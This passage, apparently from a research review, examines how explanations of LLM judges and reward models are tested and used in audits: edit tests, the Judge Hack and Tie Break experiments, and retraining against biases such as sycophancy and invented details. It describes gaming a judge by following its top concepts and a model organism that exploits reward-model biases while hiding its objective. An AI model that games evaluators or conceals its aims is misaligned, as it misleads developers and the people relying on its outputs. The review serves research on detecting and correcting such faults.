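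He and colleagues ran several tests on the same explanations, and the results differed from test to test. For the reward model FsfairX, explanations based on Jiang and colleagues' preset attributes predicted the preferred response 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o's did so 74.6% of the time, but GPT-4o's proposals passed the edit test much more often. After He and colleagues trained a small model on the results of edits, its explanations predicted 91.6% of preferences, yet more than half of its proposals still failed the edit test.

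Part of that 91.6% may come from explanations that reveal which response scored higher. The small model apparently has access to this information, and it describes behaviour that is clearer in the higher-scoring response. Anyone who can match the description to a response can then pick the winner, whether or not the behaviour affected the score.

### Matching descriptions and editing responses

Movva and colleagues check whether an LLM can recognise a feature from its description. This tests whether people can trust the description, but it doesn't involve the judge, so a description can match its feature perfectly even if the feature has no effect on any verdict.

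Gajcin and colleagues check proposed concepts against the words that most affected the judge's label. They use LIME, a standard tool, to estimate which words those are, and an LLM then discards any concept that doesn't fit them. In one example, a judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. LIME picks out "cut off", which supports the concept of cutting off heads. This test is better than asking only whether a concept sounds right. But "cut off" would also fit violence, injury or cruelty, and the test can't show which of these concepts the judge responded to, if any.

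Editing the response and running the judge again gives more direct evidence, although success rates depend on how large a change counts as success and on what else the editor altered. An edit can also miss a true reason when there are several. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows this in another task, in which LLMs explained to people why a rule-based system had denied their requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. An LLM correctly tells the family about the assets, but the family would be turned down again if it fixed only that.

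Suppose an LLM judge would choose a response for its correct answer alone, or for its clear layout alone. Removing only one of these properties leaves the verdict unchanged, so a test that looks only for changed verdicts would wrongly reject both reasons. Reward models are easier to study in this respect because a drop in the score is visible even when the winner stays the same.

### Judge Hack

If a judge really responds to certain concepts, another LLM should be able to win more comparisons by following them. Calderon and colleagues test this with a method they call Judge Hack. For each domain, they picked the four concepts with the largest weights in their explanation of each judge: the LLMs Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and the reward model QRM.

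Two other LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, then answered 400 new queries, 50 from each domain. Each answered every query once with no extra instructions, once when told to consider the judge's top four concepts, and once when told to consider four random domain-specific concepts. The judge compared each concept-guided response with the plain one, for 4,800 comparisons in total. The table gives the win rate against the plain responses, counting a tie as half a win.

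| Judge | LLM writing the responses | Judge's top four concepts | Four random concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The judge's top concepts beat the random ones in every row, by 10 to 21 points. Each win rate is based on 400 comparisons, so gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

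The results are easy to misread without the random concepts as a control. GPT-4o-mini reached a win rate of 85.9% with the top concepts, but it also reached 65.1% with random ones, so some of its success came simply from having a list of things to consider. For QRM and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the control makes the explanation look better. The top concepts brought no advantage over a plain response, but random concepts did considerably worse. This suggests that following a list made QRM less likely to prefer the responses, and that choosing the right concepts made up for it.

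The control therefore rules out the possibility that any four concepts would do as well, but it doesn't show that the top concepts are specific to the judge. The random concepts may have included narrow ones, such as whether a recipe can be modified, while the top concepts often included broad virtues such as expertise, which most judges probably like. A stricter control would use another judge's top concepts, or four concepts that an LLM guesses any judge would like.

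The test also doesn't isolate the named property. An LLM instructed to show depth of knowledge will probably also write longer, more formal answers. In the invented legal example, instructions to be accurate and cautious could easily have the same effect, and the answers would then win even if the judge's choices depended only on length and formality. The writer also follows all four concepts at once, so a single one could account for the whole gain.

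### Tie Break

Calderon and colleagues' other test uses the comparisons on which an LLM judge changes its verdict when the order of the responses is reversed. These comparisons, which they call ties, made up 10.7% to 32.1% of the total, depending on the judge and the prompt.

The researchers fitted one regression to the judge's choices and another to people's, leaving out the ties. They then asked an LLM which of the tied responses better followed four concepts. They chose these concepts at random, by the largest weights for the judge, by the largest weights for people, or by how far people's weights exceeded the judge's. The last method should direct the LLM to qualities that matter to people but have little effect on the judge's choices.

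Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each settled the ties from five judge set-ups. The table summarises the ten results as gains in agreement with people over leaving the ties unresolved.

| Concepts used to settle the ties | Average gain | Lowest and highest gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.2 points | 1.7 to 5.2 |
| The judge's top concepts | 4.1 points | 2.1 to 7.3 |
| People's top concepts | 5.0 points | 2.9 to 6.3 |
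| Concepts people weigh more than the judge | 6.7 points | 4.0 to 10.8 |

The concepts that people weigh more than the judge does beat random ones in all ten cases, so the explanations contain useful information about human choices. Calderon and colleagues also tried asking for an overall verdict again. In the eight cases where this meant using a different LLM or prompt, it gained 3.8 points on average. This was at least as good as using random concepts, and roughly half the gain from the best concepts may come from asking again.

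These gains apply only to the ties. The largest gain, 10.8 points, was for the set-up with the fewest ties, so it would raise agreement over all comparisons by only about 1.2 points.

Tie Break, too, is more a prediction test than a test of the judge's explanation, because success depends on agreement with people. It shows that concepts fitted to some human choices help an LLM predict others, but a concept people didn't care about could help just as much if it overlapped with one they did. Calderon and colleagues describe the evidence from both tests as indirect, which seems right. Judge Hack is more informative about what a judge responds to, because it changes the responses.

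### Asking people or LLMs to rate explanations

Comparing explanations with people's reasons mainly tests whether the explanations are plausible, and a study of legal predictions shows how far plausibility can diverge from faithfulness. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two methods to extract the passages that mattered most to each prediction.

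One method, MaRC, did well in two automatic tests of faithfulness. The first measures how much of its confidence the model keeps when it is given only the extracted passages. MaRC scored 0.61, compared with 0.25 for random passages. The second measures how much the model's confidence falls when the extracted passages are removed. MaRC scored 0.78, compared with 0.45.

A legal expert found that in seven of ten cases, MaRC's passages neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to conclude that there was one. The same was true of the second method, ISR, in nine of ten cases. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based".

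The passages may be faithful despite the expert's ratings. If the model really relied on such fragments, a coherent legal argument would have been the wrong explanation. The sample is small, and the automatic tests sometimes gave conflicting results. Still, keeping only the explanations that experts find convincing could mean discarding those that reveal the worst flaws in how a model judges responses.

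Experts are expensive, so researchers often have an LLM do the rating. Namazov and colleagues had three LLMs rate the same legal passages as an expert. The highest agreement between an LLM and the expert was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to quite high.

Arunkumar V tests LLM raters more strictly, using denied requests for which the rules determine exactly whether an explanation is valid. An explanation is valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, with the request unchanged. Three LLMs rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5, once for whether the reasons were correct and once for whether acting on them would work. The table covers denials with several reasons, and the AUC measures how well each rating separated valid explanations from the rest.

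| LLM rater | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUC, correctness | AUC, whether acting on it would work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The raters judged nearly every explanation correct and barely distinguished the valid ones from the rest. Their high ratings are partly fair, since an explanation can give a true reason and still be useless to the applicant. But the correctness ratings also poorly predicted whether an explanation named a rule that had applied, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.56.

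Two of the three raters did very well when asked about the outcome. This suggests asking an LLM rater whether changing the cited property would change the verdict, rather than whether the explanation is correct. However, the study concerns a different task, in which written rules determine the decision. Nobody has such rules for a reward model, so an LLM rater would have to guess how the reward model would react to the change. It is safer to make the change and run the reward model again.

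LLM raters can also be swayed by persuasive explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 LLM judges questions about images, along with candidate answers. Adding a plausible explanation made the judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. These explanations defended answers rather than preferences, but an LLM rating an explanation of a preference also has to avoid mistaking a fluent argument for evidence.

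### One family of models in several roles

All these tests rely heavily on LLMs, and models from one developer often do several jobs. Calderon and colleagues, for instance, took their concepts and scores from Gemini 1.5 Pro and also used it as one of their judges. The studies by Movva and colleagues and by He and colleagues used OpenAI's models in several roles.

The tests can miss a preference that the models involved share. Suppose Gemini models favour a certain style of phrasing that they can't describe. Gemini will not name it as a concept, but may give responses written in that style high scores for clarity. The regression will then attribute the judge's preference to clarity. If another Gemini model tries to write clearly, it may produce the same phrasing and win. The explanation would pass the prediction test and Judge Hack, although clarity had nothing to do with the judge's choices.

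The Judge Hack results are compatible with this worry but don't confirm it. The top concepts' advantage over random ones was about 20 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and 10 to 14 points with GPT-4o and QRM. The larger advantage may be due to Gemini's several roles, or Gemini's preferences may be easier to describe. The gains for GPT-4o and QRM show that the method can find something about judges outside the Gemini family.

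Explanations can also be tested on models from other families. After their experiment with reversed choices, Findeis and colleagues gave the best set of GPT-4o's principles to Anthropic's Claude models. The principles worked fairly well for Claude too, with some loss, so they weren't usable only by GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same developer as GPT-4o, did no better than chance with principles from this experiment. The ability to follow unusual instructions seems to have mattered more than belonging to the same family.

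In Arunkumar V's study, leaving out each rater's own explanations changed its AUC by no more than 0.005, so LLMs don't always noticeably favour their own work. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand to check the LLM that extracted the cited facts, and reached the same conclusion about validity on 95% of them. A check like this takes a day or two and would strengthen most studies of preferences.

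### Whether explanations help people predict or correct a judge

Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict a judge's decisions. Gajcin and colleagues ran this test with 18 people from their own organisation. Half saw GloVE's rules, and the other half saw an explanation from an older method based on important words. Each person then predicted whether an LLM judge would label each of ten prompts harmful.

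People who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the other group. The difference was not significant, though they rated GloVE as more useful. With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that either method helped. Gajcin and colleagues report that participants struggled to understand the rules, even though the rules matched the judges' labels well on most datasets.

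Studies of people working with an AI system's answers have produced conflicting findings on whether explanations affect reliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an LLM's answer whether it was right or wrong. Someone using explanations to audit a judge might likewise come to trust its mistakes.

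*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a more encouraging result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an LLM's explanation agreed with 89.2% of correct AI answers and recovered from 47.5% of incorrect ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations of LSAT questions may help because a reader can check each step of the argument. To check a claim that a reward model prefers formal language, a reader needs the reward model's scores, which aren't in the explanation.

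Explanations may help people more when researchers train LLMs to write them for that purpose. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and gave them an LLM's list of features to look for. People were right in only 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, although the LLMs could do the task well themselves. The researchers then trained an LLM to write explanations, rewarding those that a model of human decisions predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment, these explanations raised accuracy to an estimated 63.7%. Explanations trained on an LLM's preferences did at least 8 points worse, which is another reason not to rely on LLM ratings.

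None of these experiments had people correct a judge that compares two responses. A direct test would be to show auditors a judge's past verdicts, give explanations to only some of them, and compare how well the two groups predict or correct its next verdicts.

### Planting a preference and trying to recover it

The lack of a list of true reasons would matter less if researchers created the preference themselves, because they could then check whether an explanation method recovers it.

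Findeis and colleagues tested explanations on three datasets of 30 pairs each. Each dataset was built from three known rules, with ten pairs per rule. The first used arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second used rules that LLMs already tend to follow, such as preferring truthful answers to false ones, and the third used the reverse of those rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo derived principles from the choices in each dataset, then used those principles to reproduce the choices.

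The derived principles clearly improved agreement with the arbitrary and reversed choices. Agreement with the ordinary choices was already high and stayed high. More importantly, the principles often closely resembled the planted rules. In a similar test by Henneking and Beger, derived principles reproduced 92% to 94% of the choices, but unrelated principles, such as preferring cats, still reproduced 62.5%. Henneking and Beger suspect that the rejected responses were so harmful that the LLM avoided them regardless of the principles.

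These experiments show that the method can recover simple rules from clean data, but real preferences involve many overlapping reasons. Findeis and colleagues also tested their principles on the same 30 pairs that had produced them. The rules determined the labels in a dataset, not the behaviour of a trained judge. A reward model might learn a planted rule only partly, or learn something else that overlaps with it.

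Researchers do not seem to have published a test that trains a reward model to have a known preference and then checks whether an explanation method can find it. The closest substitutes check whether a method finds biases that other researchers have already documented. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench 2 and found patterns involving length, formatting and apologetic refusals, without instructions to look for them. This result is reassuring, but it comes from analysing the benchmark's responses, not a particular reward model. Testing for known biases also can't show how many unknown ones a method misses, or how many of its other findings are false.

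A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Shi and colleagues have already trained reward models on data in which they swapped the labels of selected safety pairs, though they did so to test their selection method. Someone could similarly swap labels to favor responses with an unlikely property, such as ending with a proverb, and train a second reward model on the unaltered data. They could then score responses rewritten with and without proverbs to confirm that only the altered model had learned to reward them. Researchers who didn't know which property had changed would try to explain both models' preferences. A good method should rank proverbs highly only for the altered model and report few other differences between the two.

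## What explanations have contributed to audits of judges and reward models

In an audit of a judge or reward model, the auditor looks for preferences that the developer wouldn't want and tries to remove them. The auditor collects the model's verdicts, explains them, decides which preferences are unwanted, confirms by experiment that the model has them, corrects the training data or the model, and tests again.

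An auditor of the reward model that preferred the tenant's numbered list might collect its scores for many pairs of legal answers and find that lists tend to win. She would then have to decide whether this is a fault, since numbered steps can help a worried tenant. If she thinks it is, she could merge some lists into paragraphs and check that the scores fall. She could then retrain the model on pairs in which a good prose answer beats a worse one with a list, and check that the preference has weakened without harming the model's other judgements.

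Explanations matter mostly in the second step, and an auditor who already suspects a bias involving lists can skip that step. An explanation is therefore worth producing if it reveals something that a test for known biases would have missed, or if it leads to a better correction.

Four studies cover most of the procedure, and they differ in where they get the biases they examine. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, start from five biases they already suspect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have LLMs propose the biases. The third study, by He and colleagues, uses RewardExplainer, the small model they trained on the results of edits. The fourth, by Movva and colleagues, uses their autoencoder features.

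| Study | How it finds preferences | Who decides what is unwanted | Experiment on responses | Correction and new test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Starts from a fixed list | A majority of three people | Yes | Retrains the reward models |
| Wang and colleagues | LLM proposals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the researchers | Yes | None |
| He and colleagues | RewardExplainer | Disagreement with people, then GPT-5.5 | Yes | Retrains the reward models |
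| Movva and colleagues | Autoencoder features | The researchers | No, but they read examples | Relabels data and trains a new reward model |

### Testing five suspected biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five properties: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each property, they had GPT-4o produce 100 pairs of responses in which one response has more of it, using Reber and colleagues' double rewrite to limit side effects. They then compared people's choices with those of three LLM judges and four open reward models, all four trained on the same Skywork preference data.

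The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, but the reasons differed by property. They chose the longer response 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the response with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they didn't share people's dislike of jargon, though they didn't favor it either. If the models' choices on the jargon pairs had been unrelated to people's, these rates would have produced disagreement on about 49% of those pairs. The actual figure was slightly over 50%.

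An audit needs people's choices as well as the model's. The reward models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. From the models' choices alone, structure would look like the worst of the five biases.

The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the more flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

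Human judgments are a weaker standard for some properties than for others. Judging from the published agreement rates, all three annotators agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, even after the researchers had removed ties and three-way splits. The figure for vagueness was 57%, but the researchers annotated those pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. Since they knew what the study was about, the large gap on vagueness is less convincing than it would be with independent experts.

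Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response was structured, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers suspect that reward models turn small imbalances like these into stronger preferences.

#### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted property, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred one unchanged. They trained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per property to teach them not to give the property a higher score. For two of the properties, structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

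| Property | Change in how often the reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for sycophancy and structure, by amounts small enough to be chance. A rise would be expected, though, because the reward models hadn't favoured these properties more than people did, so pushing the models away from them could only widen the gap.

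The reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of writing jargon or vague prose, because GPT-4o added the properties to both the training and test pairs using the same instructions. The researchers compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models given the same amount of extra ordinary data.

### Letting language models propose the biases

Testing for a fixed list of five biases can't reveal any others, so Wang and colleagues search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They define a bias as a property that raises the reward model's average score when an LLM adds it to a response, but makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to choose that response.

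The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had LLMs generate prompts for each. Six small and medium-sized language models answered the prompts. Another LLM then read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores from the reward model, and proposed properties that might explain the differences in score. The researchers reversed the scores they showed this LLM so that it would look for flaws in the answers the reward model had scored highly.

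The search then runs in rounds. In each one, an LLM adds each proposed property to sample answers, and the reward model and Claude compare the versions. The search keeps the properties on which they differ most, and an LLM writes variations of them for the next round. At the end, three LLMs from different developers make the edits, which reduces the risk that the result comes from how one LLM edits. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and keep only the properties they consider undesirable.

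This left 17 candidates from seven of the topics. On new prompts, ten of the 17 passed a statistical test for both the reward model's preference and Claude's dislike.

An open search found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to text with extra spaces between the words. The search started from an answer that contained a typo. The first proposal, spelling mistakes, lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points, and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. A later variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91, although Claude chose the spaced version only 22% of the time. A list of suspected biases would be very unlikely to include extra spacing, so this is good evidence that an open search can find things a fixed list would miss.

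More worryingly, the reward model favored invented details in answers to questions about events that never happened. One candidate feature was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official, so the researchers tested invented details in general. These raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry rule. Claude chose the versions with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

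Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra spaces may never affect a chat assistant, because a language model in training would rarely produce them and so rarely get the higher score. Invented details are a much more realistic danger, since language models already produce them.

To check what the search might miss, the researchers planted preferences by adding a fixed bonus to a reward model's score whenever a response contained a list, a heading or an opening such as "Sure". The LLM could still propose the right property when random noise was large compared with the bonus, and it did best when the property was neither very rare nor very common among the responses. The test is useful because the right answer is known, but it covers only the first round of proposals, and an added bonus is simpler than a preference that a reward model has learned.

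The researchers also tried to find biases with sparse autoencoders, but report that their first attempts were less successful. They ran the full search on only one reward model, because the calls to Claude were expensive, and they didn't try to correct the biases they found.

### From explanations to a corrected reward model

He et al. carried out all six steps. They scored 50 pairs with each reward model and used RewardExplainer to propose behaviours that might explain the scores. They kept a behaviour only if the reward model's ranking of the pair differed from people's and the behaviour passed the edit test in both directions. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining proposals.

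For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspect behaviours:

- padding an answer with repetition;
- using polished or prestigious language;
- restating the user's own context;
- broadening the answer beyond the request;
- sounding more decisive than the content justifies;
- adding precise figures for uncertainty.

The behaviours are more specific than "length" or "confidence", but they may be less new than they seem. About a fifth of RewardExplainer's training examples came from datasets of known reward hacks, including the pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Padding, prestigious language and restating the user's context closely resemble three properties in that study.

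To correct the reward model, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to add one behaviour at a time to rejected responses. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred response was still better and didn't show the behaviour itself. They started with 500 pairs per behaviour, and for RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs passed, about a quarter of the total. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and retrained the reward model. As a control, they retrained another copy on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

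RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, while JudgeBench tests general ability to judge.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX 8B | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| RewardHackBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RewardHackBench | Skywork V2 1.7B | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
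| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX 8B | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| JudgeBiasBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Skywork V2 1.7B | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
| JudgeBench | FsfairX 8B | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| JudgeBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| JudgeBench | Skywork V2 1.7B | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

On RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral-7B gained 8.48 points, but ordinary data alone gave it 6.00, so the targeted pairs account for at most 2.48 points, or 29% of the gain. They account for more of the gain on JudgeBiasBench, 4.44 of 5.50 points. For the stronger Skywork model, they made almost no difference. Its RewardHackBench percentages are consistent with a test of 967 items, so its advantage over the control is about four items.

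General ability changed little. With targeted data, FsfairX scored 1.72 points higher on JudgeBench than the original model, while RM-Mistral-7B scored 1.33 points lower than its original and Skywork 0.40 lower.

The results by category don't fit the explanations very well. Most of the six behaviours concern style or presentation, yet RM-Mistral-7B did slightly worse with targeted data than with ordinary data alone on RewardHackBench's "surface" category (83.33 against 86.36) and "style" category (75.13 against 75.65). The gain from targeted data came from items about broken reasoning, sycophancy and going off topic. The targeted pairs may have taught the reward model to give more weight to substance in general. That would be welcome, but it would also mean that the exact list of behaviours mattered less.

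A better control would use the same rewriting procedure with a ready-made list of properties, such as the five that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Without it, we can't tell whether the 2.48 points came from RewardExplainer's explanations or whether almost any sensible set of biased rewrites would have produced them.

### Relabelling votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues corrected the training data instead of an existing reward model. To counter Chatbot Arena users' votes against refusals, they swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data.

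They compared it with the same reward model trained on the original votes. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. The original score was far below chance, so training on the original votes had made the reward model favour unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error.

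This is the largest improvement in any of the four studies, but the comparison leaves out two obvious alternatives. One is relabelling random pairs, which would show whether the choice of pairs mattered. Shi and colleagues included a control like this when they flipped safety labels with SAFER. The other is having an LLM search for refusals of harmful requests. Other researchers had already reported that training on Arena data harms safety, so someone could have thought of this search without an autoencoder. Even so, the feature identified the cause and the pairs responsible, which a low benchmark score doesn't do.

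The explanation also suggested a second problem that a search for refusals would have missed. Users favoured sexual descriptions and roleplay, even in pairs without an explicit refusal.

The same correction changes Arena's public ranking of models, so the choice of which votes to correct can determine which company's model appears better. After the relabelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 66%. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

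### Who decides that a preference is a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues count a reward model as wrong when it departs from the majority human choice. Movva and colleagues reverse human choices that they consider unsafe. By the first standard, a reward model that learned from Arena to score refusals lower would be correct. Few developers would accept that, so agreement with people can't be the only test.

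Using an LLM as the standard is cheaper, but moves the problem to the LLM's developer. Wang and colleagues expect any sufficiently capable and well-aligned judge to work, and they also check the results by hand. Some of their 17 candidates are still debatable. For example, one is suggesting that a believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which some readers would find condescending and others kind.

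Friendliness is even harder to judge. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B favours friendly, validating language, and they suggest this may be connected to sycophancy. But someone asking for help after a bereavement may reasonably want warmth, while someone asking for a tax deadline may only want the date. Even the sycophancy test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a fairly mild version. GPT-4o had to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without overdoing it, and people chose the result about half the time.

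A more useful standard is what the preference outweighs. A reward model that picks the friendlier of two equally correct answers may not need fixing, but one that picks a friendly wrong answer over a plain correct one does. He and colleagues partly follow this standard, because they train only on pairs in which the preferred response is better in substance. But they also require that the preferred response doesn't show the suspect behaviour, so a reward model trained only on these pairs could learn that the behaviour is always bad. Adding pairs in which the better response also shows the behaviour would reduce this risk.

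Movva and colleagues suggest letting the weight on harmless matters of style vary by person, while keeping it fixed for politics and values. They tested this on the preference for lists over paragraphs. Using up to 16 conversations from each annotator, they improved the AUC of predictions of that annotator's other choices by 1.1%. The gain was small, but the approach lets a developer decide openly which tastes to accommodate.

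### Whether publishing a judge's preferences helps people exploit it

An explanation of what a judge rewards also shows how to score higher with that judge. Calderon and colleagues' Judge Hack test showed that an LLM can win more comparisons by following a judge's top concepts. A company could do the same to raise its model's ranking without making the model more useful.

The danger is probably smaller for reward models used in training, where keeping a weakness secret would mainly hide it from people who might fix it. A language model in reinforcement learning receives the scores directly and can find the weakness by trial and error, even if no one has described it. If the reward model is open, anyone can also run a search like that of Wang and colleagues.

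Language models can also learn about reward models from text. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits reward model biases while hiding that it does so. The model replicates one from an earlier exercise in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The developers of the earlier model first trained it on invented documents describing the biases, then deliberately trained it to exploit some of them, so the exercise doesn't show that reading about a bias is enough to make a model exploit it. But the exercise does make that possibility worth taking seriously, since published audits may end up in training data.

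The case for delaying publication of an explanation is strongest for a closed judge that ranks competing models and will stay in use unchanged. Its operator could correct the judge before publishing the explanation. Prompt publication seems better for an open reward model, because its users need to know what they are training on.

### What laboratories have made public

No laboratory appears to have published an explanation of the reward models it uses to train its commercial chat assistants. Laboratories may audit these models and keep the results private, but outsiders can't check whether they do or what they find.

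The public evidence comes from open reward models, public preference datasets and outside tests of closed LLM judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for instance, includes verdicts from judges made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the researchers could retrain only the open reward models. Meta advised on the study by Movva and colleagues, who ran all the experiments at the University of California, Berkeley. Sheshadri and colleagues released a testbed model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

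Results for open reward models may not carry over to private ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that the models' leanings on human values vary with the language model each was built from. A private reward model built from a different language model could therefore have different faults, even if its developer used the same preference data.

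Developers could report more without releasing model weights. The search by Wang and colleagues needs only responses and scores, so a developer could run it privately and publish the biases it found, its criteria for calling them biases, and the results before and after correction. Fein and colleagues correct some simple biases inside the reward model instead of with new training data, and developers could also report the effects of such corrections.
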